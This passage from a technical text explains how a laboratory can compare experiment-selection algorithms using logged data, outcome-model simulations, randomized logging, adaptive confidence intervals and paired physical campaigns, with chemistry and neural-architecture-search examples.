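The average utility over many simulated campaigns is the estimate of $V(\pi_1)$.

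In the earlier campaign with three ligands, replay ended at step 3 because nobody had run ligand 3 at 60 degrees. The model can predict a yield for that run, say 67 per cent. This is higher than ligand 2's 64, so the target heats ligand 3 in its last two runs, and the model predicts those yields too. Three of the five results are predictions, and the target made its last two choices only because of the first prediction.

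The method doesn't need propensities. Suppose the evaluator starts with a prior $p(f)$ over possible yield surfaces and updates it with the log. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(f\mid D_T)\;\propto\; p(f)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(x_t\mid D_{t-1})\,p(y_t\mid x_t,f)\;\propto\; p(f)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x_t,f).$$

The logging selector chose each experiment based on results already in the log, so the factors $\pi_0$ are the same for every surface $f$ and cancel. This holds whether the selector was random or deterministic.

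The factors don't cancel if the logger knew something about the reaction that the log doesn't record. In the special catalyst example, a model without a column for substrate difficulty reverses the ranking, just as weighting did. A similar problem arises when a chemist avoids a solvent because she knows it never works. Her avoidance is evidence that the solvent is bad, but the model has no results for that solvent and predicts something near the average.

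Overlap still matters, because the model has to extrapolate where the log has no data. Weighting often fails visibly, with an estimate of zero or 30 million per cent, but an outcome model may predict a plausible 62 per cent for an untested ligand whether the log holds ten similar ligands or none. *Gryffin* (2020) describes a model fitted to 88 coupling reactions with seven ligands, each coded as a separate category. This is enough to simulate searches among those seven ligands, but gives the model no basis for predicting results for an eighth.

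### Why predicted means are not enough

The simplest way to generate a result is to return the model's mean prediction. Suppose two untested conditions each have a predicted yield of 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and the target will run both. If the evaluator uses the means, the better of the two yields 60. But one of them will probably turn out better than the other, and the selector keeps the better one. For two normal predictions with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the expected maximum is

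$$E\big[\max(f_1,f_2)\big]=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}},$$

where $\pi$ is here the number 3.14. This gives 68.5 if the errors are independent and 62.7 if they have a correlation of 0.9, as they might if the two conditions differ by only a few degrees. Using the means therefore undervalues selectors that explore. Drawing each result independently overvalues a selector that tests many similar conditions, and it also breaks the link by which one result tells the selector something about its neighbours.

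The remedy is to draw a whole yield surface from the model and keep it fixed for one simulated campaign. For a Gaussian process over the 100 conditions of the running example, the model supplies a vector of means $m$ and a 100 × 100 covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The evaluator finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top=\Sigma$, draws 100 independent standard normal numbers $z$, and computes

$$\tilde f=m+Lz,\qquad y_{t+1}=\tilde f(x_{t+1})+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

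where $\varepsilon$ is fresh measurement noise at every step. The next campaign gets a new surface. If the model is an ensemble of networks, the evaluator can pick one member at random and use it for the whole campaign. Ordinary normal draws can exceed 100 per cent (a prediction of 90 with a standard deviation of 15 does so a quarter of the time), so it is better to model a transformed yield that stays between 0 and 100.

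Keeping the surface fixed separates uncertainty about the true yield from measurement noise. Suppose a condition has a predicted yield of 60, with a standard deviation of 15 for the model's uncertainty and 3 for measurement noise, and a selector runs it five times. On a fixed surface, the best of the five readings is on average 3.5 points above the true yield, which gives 63.5 when averaged over possible surfaces. If the evaluator instead draws each reading afresh from the full prediction, the average best reading is 77.8, because each repeat also draws a new true yield, while the real reaction has only one.

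Some well-known benchmarks make a fresh draw for every experiment. In *Olympus*, Häse, Aldeghi and colleagues (2020) fitted neural networks to ten chemistry and materials datasets and proposed them as test problems for 18 search strategies. Each simulated experiment returns a sample from the network's prediction. This is reasonable if the purpose is a realistic noisy problem and the data determine the surface well, but it is a poor way to estimate $V(\pi_1)$ from a small log, where most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the surface.

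Modeling the noise requires separate data, usually from repeated experiments. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark built from costly tuning tasks for language models, fits a separate noise model for one task, using five repeats at each of 100 settings to estimate the noise. A smooth outcome model removes the noise in the log, and if the evaluator does not add it back, the task becomes too easy. A selector that favors settings with lucky readings would then look as good as one that checks those readings.

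As with bounds, the evaluator should run both selectors on the same surfaces and record the difference on each. Suppose the target's best yield is 2 points higher on average over 1,000 surfaces, and the difference has a standard deviation of 6 across surfaces. The standard error of that average is only 0.2, but the laboratory's reaction is a single surface, on which the difference could easily be −4 or +8. Simulating more campaigns would not reduce this uncertainty.

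### How the old selector shapes the model

A logging selector that found a good region early will have run most of its experiments there, so a model trained on its log predicts outcomes well in that region and poorly elsewhere. Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2021) measured how much the source of the data matters in *EXPObench*. They ran several optimization programs on computationally demanding simulations, including one that calculates the pressure loss in a pipe of a given shape. They then trained prediction models on the first 500 evaluations from one program at a time and tested them on the 1,000 best shapes found by any program.

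A Gaussian process trained on data from a program called SMAC had an average error of 0.44 on the best shapes. With data from random search the error was 1.15, and with data from a program called DONE it was 1.89. For scale, the simulation gives shapes that violate its constraints a penalty value of 2, worse than any valid shape. DONE had got stuck among invalid shapes, so its log probably contained little except the penalty, and the model seems to have predicted something close to the penalty even for excellent designs. (Some of SMAC's advantage may be spurious, because the test shapes came from the same runs as the training data.)

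The training error did not reveal this, as it was below one millionth in all three cases and smallest for DONE. A random forest trained on the random-search data had a much higher training error, 0.15, but its error on the best shapes was 0.76, compared with 1.15 for the Gaussian process.

Published chemical data often lack failures, which tends to make models too optimistic about untested conditions. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) uses reaction datasets in which most outcomes are good because expert chemists designed the search spaces. To make the datasets more like real campaigns, the paper alters the starting molecules by computer and adds reactions that a random forest predicted would give poor results. This makes the test problem harder, but the forest was trained on the same data, which contain few failures, so it is unknown whether the added reactions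 would really fail.

Predictions can make up nearly all of such a dataset. *Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* (2025) uses predicted yields to expand one dataset from 576 measured reactions to 87,203 and another from 384 to 38,610, and sets predicted yields below 5 per cent to zero. Less than 1 per cent of the results in each dataset are measurements. The measured reactions also came from optimization campaigns, so how the earlier programs chose reactions may affect the predictions for all the others.

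### Errors that a selector seeks out

A model can be accurate on average and be useless for evaluating selectors. Suppose it predicts 99 of the 100 conditions perfectly, but predicts a 95 per cent yield for a condition that really yields 20. Its average error is only 0.75 points. Every competent selector will look for the highest yield and find that condition, so the evaluator will conclude that they all reach 95. A selector that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find the error, and so receives a higher score.

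*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that the problem can remain even when a model fits well. For some families of functions, a model can learn almost all values accurately from a moderate number of samples, and a good solution is easy to find by querying the true function. Yet no method can reliably find a good solution from the samples alone, because the best solution depends on a small part of the function that random samples almost never reveal.

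Their own results are more encouraging, because in several settings the model needs to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits. An evaluator comparing two selectors therefore needs a model that is accurate at the points each one visits. A model fitted to the old selector's log may well be accurate at the points the old selector visits but not at those the new one visits.

Drawing whole surfaces helps here, provided the model is honest about its uncertainty. A condition with a high predicted yield and a wide error range will then yield 95 on some surfaces and 20 on others. But in a region without data, the width of that range comes from assumptions about how quickly yields change, and 20 measurements are a weak test of those assumptions. (The smoothness bounds described earlier depend on a similar assumption.)

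The type of model matters too, because each type favours certain selectors. If the target uses a Gaussian process and the evaluator draws surfaces from the same kind of Gaussian process, the target's assumptions about the reaction are exactly right in every simulated campaign, as they never are for a real reaction. A random forest averages logged yields, so it can't predict a yield above the best one in the log. If that yield is 93 per cent and the fifth good condition would give 97, no simulated campaign can find the 97. The forest's surfaces also consist of flat steps, so the simulations can't show whether a selector is good at fine-tuning a temperature.

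### Tests with neural networks

The most thorough tests of model-based evaluation come from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for the best design for a neural network. Each experiment trains one network and measures its accuracy. For *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020), Zela, Siems and colleagues collected about 60,000 trained networks from a space of more than $10^{18}$ designs. About half came from random search and most of the rest from other search programs. They fitted models to these results to predict accuracy, then ran the search programs using the models' predictions.

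They first tested whether a model could predict the outcomes of networks chosen by a program whose data it was not trained on. The table shows four cases for one of their models. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. The rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the networks in the right order.

| Program left out | $R^2$ on its networks | Rank correlation |
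|---|---|---|
| RE | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| BANANAS | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GDAS | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DARTS | −0.09 | 0.78 |

The model failed on DARTS, a program that tends to choose networks with many "skip connections", which pass data on without processing it. Such networks do badly, and without DARTS the model's training data contained few extreme cases. The model correctly ranked these networks below others but did not predict how much worse they were. BANANAS, by contrast, chose mostly good networks, so the model predicted their accuracy well but had trouble ordering them.

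Zela and colleagues also compared whole simulated searches with real ones. A program's simulated progress broadly resembled its real progress, even when the model had been fitted without that program's data. They then refitted the models using only the 23,746 networks from random search, so that no other program could have influenced the data. Predictions for the best networks became less accurate, but the simulated searches remained realistic. These comparisons are limited by having only one real run per program, because each run required 115 days of computing on one graphics processor.

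A stronger test was to predict the result of a run that nobody had carried out. Earlier researchers had found that local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to its best design, did poorly in this space. Simulations at the original budget gave the same result, but when the team extended them to about ten times that budget, local search went from the worst method to one of the best. Longer runs on real networks confirmed the change. The team also trained the successive best designs from a simulated search. The predicted and measured orders mostly agreed (rank correlation 0.73), though the model's predictions were slightly too high for some of the last designs, as one would expect if the search had exploited the model's errors.

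The model predicted a network's average result more accurately than a table of single training runs did. Zela and colleagues tested this on a complete table of 423,000 networks, using one run per network to predict the average of two others. The table entry was off by 0.45 percentage points on average and the model by 0.34, because the model combined information from similar networks, which smoothed out some of the noise. The model needed data from about 21,500 networks to match the table's accuracy.

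These results justify some confidence in outcome models fitted to tens of thousands of measurements, including a large random sample. They provide little evidence about a model fitted to 20 measurements from one selector. The test closest to that case fitted the model only to networks with accuracy above 92 per cent. The model then greatly overestimated the accuracy of poor networks, with an $R^2$ of −0.14. Simulated searches were still realistic for the two programs shown, perhaps because search programs mostly evaluate good designs. A laboratory can't rely on this, since a new selector may start in a region where every reaction fails.

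### Directing the model towards the new selectors

If a model can't be accurate everywhere, the evaluator can make it accurate for the choices the new selectors would make. Malmir and colleagues do this for programs that choose advertisements, using logs without propensities. They run each candidate program to find which ad it would have shown each logged user. They then train a classifier to predict whether a user-ad pair came from the log or from one of the candidates.

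The classifier's answers supply the weights. If it sees equal numbers of pairs from each source and its probabilities are accurate, then for a pair $z$

$$\frac{\text{frequency of } z \text{ under candidate } j}{\text{frequency of } z \text{ in the log}}=\frac{q_j(z)}{q_0(z)},$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the classifier's probability that the pair came from candidate $j$, and $q_0(z)$ is its probability that the pair came from the log. If the classifier gives a logged pair a probability of 0.6 for candidate $j$ and 0.2 for the log, the pair is three times as common under the candidate. Malmir and colleagues average these ratios over all the candidates, cap the largest, and use them as weights when fitting one outcome model. Logged pairs that the candidates would often produce then count for more.

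A simulation measured how often each method picked the best of up to six candidates. The last column adds a doubly robust correction, again with weights from the classifier.

| Overlap between log and candidates | Unweighted model | Weighted model | Weighted model with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| Medium | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| High | 96% | 98% | 99% |

On real traffic, the improvement was much smaller. Five candidate programs had each served a share of users in a live test, so their true click rates were known. Over 50 random subsamples of the data, the unweighted model picked the best candidate 36 per cent of the time, the weighted model 40 per cent, and the corrected one 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The unweighted and weighted models differed by only two subsamples, which could easily be chance. Weighting the logged clicks without an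 outcome model gave more accurate click rates than either uncorrected model (an average error of 4.1 per cent, against 14.1 for the unweighted model and 11.6 for the weighted one) but picked the best candidate only 24 per cent of the time. Errors change the ranking only when they differ between candidates, so a small error in one candidate's rate can do more harm than a large error shared equally by all.

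The study also offers a rule for deciding when a live test is necessary. It defines a candidate's cold-start mass $\mu_j$ as the share of its choices that the log hardly covers, meaning those for which the classifier gives the log a probability below some threshold, such as 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a candidate's estimated value is, with high probability, at most

$$\big|\hat V_j-V_j\big|\;\le\; e_j+\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}},$$

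where $e_j$ is the model's error on the choices that the log does cover, $N$ is the number of candidates, $m$ is the number of users in the evaluation, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative sample of users. More data can shrink the first and last terms but not $\mu_j$. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate costs at most twice the largest error, so with a very large log the evaluator can trust the ranking if twice the largest $\mu_j$ is an acceptable loss. Otherwise the candidates should go to a live test.

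This rule is very cautious. Even in the high-overlap simulations, the average cold-start mass was about 12 per cent, so the rule guaranteed only that the loss would not exceed 24 percentage points. The weighted model's actual average loss was zero to four decimal places. An evaluator who wants a useful guarantee will therefore send most candidates to a live test. For the real traffic, Malmir and colleagues recommend a live test because the weighted model's top two candidates differed by only 0.15 per cent on average and changed places in 24 of the 50 subsamples.

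The method suits frozen rules. In a campaign, one result can affect every later choice, so the relevant measure is the share of campaigns with at least one unsupported experiment. If each of 20 choices has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unsupported, that share is 64 per cent. An evaluator could still use the weighting idea by simulating the target selector once, giving more weight to logged experiments near those it chose, and refitting the model. But the log may hold only 20 experiments, and weighting would reduce their effective number further.

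### Checking the model before trusting it

Chemists usually check an emulator, a model that stands in for an experiment, by holding out some reactions at random and predicting them. *Gryffin* held out eight of its 88 reactions. *BoTier* (2025) chose between a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model by dividing the reactions into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. These tests are easy to pass when the held-out reactions closely resemble some in the training data, as they usually do when a campaign has tested many variations of one good condition. Passing them also doesn't show that the emulator would rank two selectors correctly.

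Comparisons of an emulator's ranking with real chemical campaigns are much harder to find, presumably because real campaigns cost money. *RECOB* (2026), a benchmark for experimental optimization in chemistry and materials science, compares existing benchmarks partly on whether they audit rankings or search paths. It also cites YAHPO Gym, an earlier benchmark of machine-learning tuning problems, which showed that checks of predictive accuracy should be accompanied by checks of how optimizers behave and rank.

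A laboratory with several campaigns should therefore hide whole campaigns from the model, preferably all the campaigns of one selector at a time. It can then compare the model's predictions with the hidden results and check whether about 80 per cent of those results fall inside the model's 80 per cent ranges. It can also rerun the hidden selector against the model and compare the simulated campaigns with the real ones. If the real campaigns reached 90, 93 and 95 per cent, but nearly all the simulated ones end between 70 and 82 per cent, the model is too pessimistic about the conditions that matter. With only one logged campaign, as in the running example, the best substitute is to fit the model to the first ten experiments and predict the last ten.

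The evaluator should also repeat the whole evaluation with different types of model, including at least one that differs from the target selector's own. If the ranking changes with the type of model, it depends on assumptions that the logged experiments haven't tested. Zela and colleagues give the same advice, and add that a benchmark should offer one version fitted to all the data and another fitted only to data that no optimizer chose.

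Finally, the evaluator should report how far the simulated campaigns stray from the data. With $m$ simulated campaigns of $T$ experiments, and a chosen limit $r$ on the distance to the nearest logged experiment $x_i$, the share of distant experiments is

$$\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\Big\{\min_i d\big(x^{(j)}_t,x_i\big)>r\Big\}.$$

The hidden campaigns can help to set $r$, for instance at the distance beyond which prediction errors become clearly larger, but distance alone is a rough guide. *ActMOF* (2026) tests an emulator for the synthesis of porous crystals by removing each of 95 measured conditions in turn. Eighteen of the conditions were far from the others. For eight of these, the model predicted that a product would form, and its errors were small (median 0.32). For the other ten, it mostly predicted no product, and its errors were all large (median 7.99). These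 ten were isolated successes that the model could not have predicted from the remaining data. The emulator never predicted a product where the experiment had given none, so its errors would only make good conditions look bad to a selector.

An invented report for two selectors in the running example might look like this:

| | Selector P | Selector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average best yield with a Gaussian process | 91% | 95% |
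| Average best yield with a random forest | 90% | 88% |
| Share of experiments far from any logged one | 15% | 70% |
| Share of campaigns whose best result is far from any logged one | 10% | 85% |

The estimate for P is fairly secure, because P mostly runs conditions near measured ones and the two models give similar figures. Q leads by 4 points with one model and trails by 2 with the other, and its best predicted results nearly always come from conditions with no data nearby. The forest's lower figure for Q may be too low, since a forest can't predict any yield above 93 per cent, the highest in the log. The laboratory could settle part of the disagreement by measuring the few distant conditions that Q chooses most often, which would cost less than a full campaign.

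## Running new campaigns that allow a valid comparison

When the old log isn't enough to rank two selectors, the laboratory has to collect new data. The extra work ranges from only computing time, added to campaigns that are going ahead anyway, to whole campaigns run just for the comparison.

### Recording the new selector's proposals

In shadow recording, the old selector keeps control of the campaign. At each step, the laboratory also gives the history to the target selector and saves its proposal before anyone knows the next result. If a chemist is making the choices, she shouldn't see these proposals, because they could influence her.

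The recordings measure how often the two selectors disagree but, like the match counts in the section on replay, not the target's campaign value. Up to the first disagreement, both selectors would have had the same history, so the recordings show where a deterministic target would first have chosen a different experiment. The laboratory can run that experiment separately and keep the result out of the old selector's history. In the invented campaign with three ligands, this would supply the missing yield of ligand 3 at 60 degrees.

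Complete agreement is more informative. If two deterministic selectors agree at every step, the target would have run the same campaign with the same result. Write $p$ for the probability that a campaign contains at least one disagreement. With best yields between 0 and 100,

$$|V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)|\le 100\,p.$$

If 20 recorded campaigns contain no disagreement, $p$ is below 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the two values differ by at most 14 points. With 100 such campaigns, the limit would be 3 points.

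Shadow recording also exposes practical faults before the new selector controls any equipment. A chemist can review the saved proposals and count how many she would have refused to run.

### Adding random choices

The laboratory can also replace some of the old selector's choices with random ones and save the propensities, along with the other fields listed earlier. This won't fix the problems with campaign weights described in the section on weighting, but it helps with single choices and outcome models. Suppose the laboratory runs ten campaigns of 20 experiments and chooses the conditions for 2 experiments in each at random. The 20 results make a fair test set for an outcome model's average error, because no selector chose those experiments. On average only one of the 20 would use a good condition, so the laboratory might draw half of them from conditions that the target proposed in shadow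 recordings.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which logging probabilities make the later estimate most accurate. They study single decisions, such as which song to recommend, that either succeed or fail. The closest laboratory case is a frozen rule that proposes one condition per substrate. With $\mu(x)$ for the probability that option $x$ succeeds, and with overlap, the ordinary weighted estimate from $N$ records has the variance

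$$\frac1N\left[\sum_x\frac{\pi_1(x)^2\,\mu(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-V(\pi_1)^2\right].$$

The logger should therefore favour options that the target is likely to choose and options that are likely to succeed. Success matters because only successful runs add their weight to the weighted sum. These two aims can conflict, which Douglas and colleagues call the trade-off between reward and coverage. If the success rates are known, the best logger makes $\pi_0(x)$ proportional to $\pi_1(x)\sqrt{\mu(x)}$.

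In their example, option A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and option B 10 per cent. The best logger picks A with probability 0.96 if the target picks it with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.25 if the target picks it with probability 0.1. In both cases the variance per record is 0.112, compared with 0.148 when the laboratory runs the target itself. A logger that splits its choices evenly would have a variance of 0.788 in the first case, so it would need seven times as many records as the best logger for the same precision.

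This advantage over running the target disappears for most laboratory programs because they are deterministic, and Douglas and colleagues prove that the best way to log data for a deterministic target is to run it. Randomized logging helps when the laboratory has several candidates or doesn't yet know which ones it will evaluate. If it knows neither the targets nor the success rates, uniform choice gives the smallest worst-case error. If it has several known candidates, the best logging policy replaces $\pi_1(x)$ with the square root of their average squared probability, $\sqrt{E[\pi_1(x)^2]}$. For example, if two of three candidates would pick A, the third would pick B, and both options succeed equally often, this policy runs A 59 per cent of the time.

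Uniform logging needs many records when there are many options. In one simulation, the target used the ten truly best of 10,000 options. A logger that used only the ten most promising options gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 records as a uniform logger gave with 100,000. But a narrow logger can miss some of the target's options, which biases the estimate.

Predicted success rates are noisy too, so Douglas and colleagues advise pulling them towards the average before using them. If the prediction errors have variance $s^2$ and the true rates have variance $\sigma^2$, the average gets a weight of $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. When the two variances are equal, a condition's predicted rate of 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent if the set averages 60 per cent.

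### Safety and cost limits on random experiments

The laboratory should remove unsafe and infeasible candidates before each random draw. If a chemist vetoes experiments after the draw, her vetoes change the propensities. The target selector must choose from the same restricted list, since the data contain nothing about the excluded candidates. If the equipment allows only two temperatures per plate, the laboratory can draw those temperatures first and then the other settings for each well.

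Even when random experiments are perfectly safe, they take the place of experiments the selector would have chosen. Douglas and colleagues describe earlier work by Wan and others on "safe" logging, which keeps the logger's average result above a fixed share of a baseline's. Suppose the old selector's choices yield 70 per cent on average, random ones yield 40, and the laboratory will accept an average of 66.5, which is 95 per cent of the old level. Each random choice lowers the yield by 30 points on average, and the laboratory can accept an average loss of 3.5, so it can make up to 3.5/30, or about 12 per cent, of its choices at random. This calculation suits a laboratory that uses the product of every run. If only the best yield counts, the laboratory instead loses the selector's choice in about two of the 20 experiments.

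Experiments that involve people, as in medicine, face stricter limits. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021), which develops confidence intervals for adaptive experiments, stresses that such experiments must meet the same ethical guidelines as classic randomized trials, especially because its method requires some exploration throughout.

### Averages and intervals from adaptive data

A laboratory may prefer to shrink the random share as the selector learns, so that it runs more of what works, but this makes the data harder to analyse. An option's average result tends to be too low, as explained in the section on replay. Importance weighting removes this bias, but the usual confidence intervals can still be wrong.

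Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option has a propensity of 0.5 for the first half of $T$ trials. For the second half, the option that has done better gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. The weighted estimate of an option's value has a variance of about $1.6/T$ with the winner's propensities and about $6/T$ with the loser's. Across repeats of the experiment, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. This mixture is not normal, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate need not cover the true value 95 per cent of the time.

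Their remedy is to give each record a second weight. Let $e_t$ be the propensity of option $x$ at step $t$, and let $\hat m_t$ be a prediction of its average outcome from the results before step $t$. Each record gets a doubly robust score, and the estimate is a weighted average of the scores:

$$\hat\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_t=x\}}{e_t}\,(y_t-\hat m_t),\qquad \hat V(x)=\frac{\sum_t h_t\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

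A score's variance is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so with $h_t=\sqrt{e_t}$ every record contributes about the same variance to the weighted sum, whichever option won. In the example, the variance of the estimate falls to about $1.5/T$ for the winner and $3.8/T$ for the loser. In a large log, the error divided by its estimated standard error is close to normal, so the usual interval works again. The weighting adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

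Hadad and colleagues tested this with three options and a version of Thompson sampling. Ordinary intervals around the sample means covered the true values far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for a poor option that received only about 50 of 100,000 trials.

The propensities must not shrink too fast. The proof requires

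$$e_t\ge C\,t^{-\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha<1,$$

for some positive constant $C$. To see why the exponent matters, suppose an option's propensity is exactly $t^{-\alpha}$. Over 1,000 trials it gets about 62 runs if $\alpha=0.5$ and about 7 if $\alpha=1$. If $\alpha=1.5$, it gets fewer than three runs on average, however long the experiment continues, and no weighting scheme can recover its value from so few.

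The requirement is stricter when the choice also depends on the case. A selector might learn to use a ligand for couplings and avoid it for oxidations, so the ligand's propensity rises for couplings and falls for oxidations. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, set the weights separately for each type of case and require $\alpha$ to be below one half. They tested adaptive weighting on 86 public datasets turned into sequences of decisions. It gave a lower error than the plain doubly robust estimate on most of them, and about half the error on many. But in a simulation where every option was equally good, only the weights that ignored the type of case gave intervals with the right coverage.

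The prediction $\hat m_t$ must not use later results. A common practice is to fit the model on one part of the log, evaluate on another, and then swap the parts. Lee and Ma (2024) point out in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data* that this relies on independent records. In an adaptive log, later choices depend on earlier results, so the evaluator has to refit the model step by step.

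None of this helps with a plain maximizer, which gives most options a propensity of zero. For such loggers, Hadad and colleagues suggest confidence sequences. These are intervals around the ordinary average that stay valid however the options are chosen and whenever the campaign stops. The intervals are often wide, and computing them requires some knowledge of the outcomes, such as that yields lie between 0 and 100.

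All these methods assume that outcomes don't drift, and they estimate the value of one option or one fixed rule. A single campaign would also give them little data. With 100 conditions and a minimum propensity of $t^{-1/2}/100$, a condition that stays at the minimum is run an average of 0.08 times in 20 steps. To learn the value of a whole campaign, the laboratory has to randomize which selector it uses.

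### Randomizing by step or by campaign

A laboratory can compare selectors $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ by tossing a coin once per campaign to decide which of them makes every choice in it. Each selector then runs about half the campaigns, and the laboratory can estimate $V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)$ by subtracting the average outcome of $\pi_0$'s campaigns from that of $\pi_1$'s. This doesn't require propensities for individual experiments, so it works equally well for deterministic programs and chemists. Tossing the coin at every step instead would rarely produce a campaign run by one selector. If the two would choose differently at all 20 steps of a campaign, the chance that a given selector makes all 20 choices is $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576.

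Randomizing by step still allows two narrower comparisons. With 40 campaigns, each selector makes about 400 choices, and the laboratory can compare how much P's and Q's choices raise the best yield on average. It can also estimate how the choice at one step affects the final result by comparing the roughly 20 campaigns in which P made that choice with the roughly 20 in which Q did. Both comparisons apply to histories that the two selectors produced together.

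When selectors share a history, one that explores is at a disadvantage. In the earlier example with four untested solvents, a scouting run could not itself improve the best yield, but it identified the solvent that gives 90 per cent. If P chooses the scouting run and the coin toss then gives Q the next choice, Q can choose that solvent and be credited with the whole improvement. A laboratory that compared average improvements per choice would conclude that P contributes nothing.

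As a compromise between these designs, the laboratory can toss the coin twice, before step 1 and again before step 11. A quarter of the campaigns then follow P throughout, a quarter follow Q throughout, a quarter switch from P to Q halfway, and a quarter switch from Q to P. With 40 campaigns, this gives about ten of each kind, enough for a rough idea of whether a selector's advantage comes early or late. However, it halves the number of campaigns that follow one selector throughout, which are the ones used in the main comparison.

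When there are few campaigns, assigning each one by an independent coin toss can split them unevenly between two selectors. With ten campaigns, there is an 11 per cent chance that one selector gets eight or more. It is better to arrange the campaigns in pairs, give each selector one campaign per pair, and toss the coin only to decide which selector goes first.

The adaptive problems return if the laboratory starts giving more campaigns to whichever selector is ahead. Keeping the assignment probability fixed avoids them, provided the number of campaigns is also fixed in advance. A laboratory that tests for significance at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none.

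### Head-to-head physical campaigns

A selector should be compared with the one the laboratory would otherwise use. Published comparisons often use something simpler. Adesiji and colleagues note that random sampling can stop at any point, while a grid or a Latin hypercube (a random design that spreads evenly over each variable) gives uneven coverage unless the laboratory fixes the number of experiments beforehand. Human-directed campaigns are the most realistic reference, but they take time and vary from person to person.

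The study of 3D-printed structures by Gongora and others, discussed earlier, compared a Bayesian program with a grid of experiments. A grid requires many experiments, but its results form a table that can be used to replay other selectors, as later researchers did with this study's table.

Liu and others (not the group that measured the 28 wells) studied perovskite solar cells with a budget of under 100 process conditions, which allowed only one physical comparison. Adesiji and colleagues report that within 85 conditions, Bayesian optimization found four times as many high-performing films as a Latin hypercube. Liu's team used a model fitted to its experimental data for comparisons with other strategies. A ratio of counts can be unreliable without repeated campaigns. If a program finds 12 good films and the reference finds 3, one more or one fewer film for the reference changes the ratio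 from 4 to 3 or 6.

A reference can also fail to reach the goal. In a search for gold nanoparticles with four ranked objectives, random sampling sometimes met three of them but never the fourth within 30 experiments. If the program reaches such a goal, the experiments give only a lower limit on its acceleration factor, because nobody knows how long the reference would have taken.

#### Matched starts and drift

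Both selectors in a pair should begin with the same data. If each selector draws its own five random starting experiments, one selector may start near the best condition by luck. The laboratory can measure one set of five and give the results to both, which also saves five experiments per pair. Each pair needs a new set, since otherwise the comparison applies only to that one start. If a selector is designed to choose its own opening experiments, the laboratory should let it do so.

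Suppose the laboratory runs all of P's campaigns in March with fresh catalyst and all of Q's in April, when the catalyst has degraded enough to lower yields by 5 points. P will seem 5 points better even if the selectors are identical, and running more campaigns on the same schedule won't correct this. The laboratory should run the two campaigns of a pair side by side, with the same reagent batches and instrument, and randomize which selector's experiment goes first each day. Each selector must receive only its own campaign's results, so that neither benefits from the other's.

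Repeating a control condition in every campaign helps detect drift. If the control yields 70 per cent in the first week and 65 in the fourth, the laboratory knows that something has changed. Running the campaigns side by side cancels out drift that lowers both selectors' yields equally. If the old catalyst ruins only the reactions that Q tends to select, running them side by side doesn't help, and the comparison holds only for catalyst of that age.

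#### How many campaigns

The number of pairs depends on how much the results vary and on how small a difference matters. Let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of the difference within a pair and $\Delta$ the smallest difference that the laboratory wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting $\Delta$, the approximate number of pairs is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\Delta^2}+2,$$

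where the added 2 allows for having to estimate $s_d$ from the same data.

We assume that each selector's best yield has a standard deviation of 6 points across campaigns, and that shared starts and batches give paired results a correlation of 0.5. Then $s_d=6\sqrt{2(1-0.5)}=6$. The table gives the requirements for campaigns of 20 experiments, without counting any savings from shared starts.

| Difference to detect | Pairs | Experiments |
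|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 | 240 |
| 5 points | 14 | 560 |
| 2 points | 73 | 2,920 |

Without pairing, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 24 campaigns per selector, or 960 experiments. The 6-point value for $s_d$ is a guess that the laboratory should replace with an estimate from its own data, though a few pilot pairs give only a rough estimate. If $s_d$ is 9 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 28 pairs.

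In the running example, measuring all 100 conditions three times would take 300 experiments, little more than half of what a 5-point comparison needs. The resulting table could then be used to evaluate any number of selectors. Head-to-head campaigns make more sense when the space is too large for a table, as with the 88,000 conditions in one search described earlier, or when the evaluation needs to include drift, failures and fine-tuning.

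These numbers apply to one reaction. A laboratory that wants to know which selector will do better on new reactions should run each pair on a different reaction. The difference between the selectors will probably vary more across reactions than within one, so the laboratory should expect to need more pairs.

### Choosing which selectors to test

At 40 experiments per pair, a laboratory can't test every candidate. Alves and colleagues examine whether old randomized data can narrow the choice. They start with data from A/B tests, which assign each case to a treatment at random with fixed probabilities. From these data, they use doubly robust estimates to rank four adaptive policies against fixed ones. They then run the policies in a simulator with known success rates.

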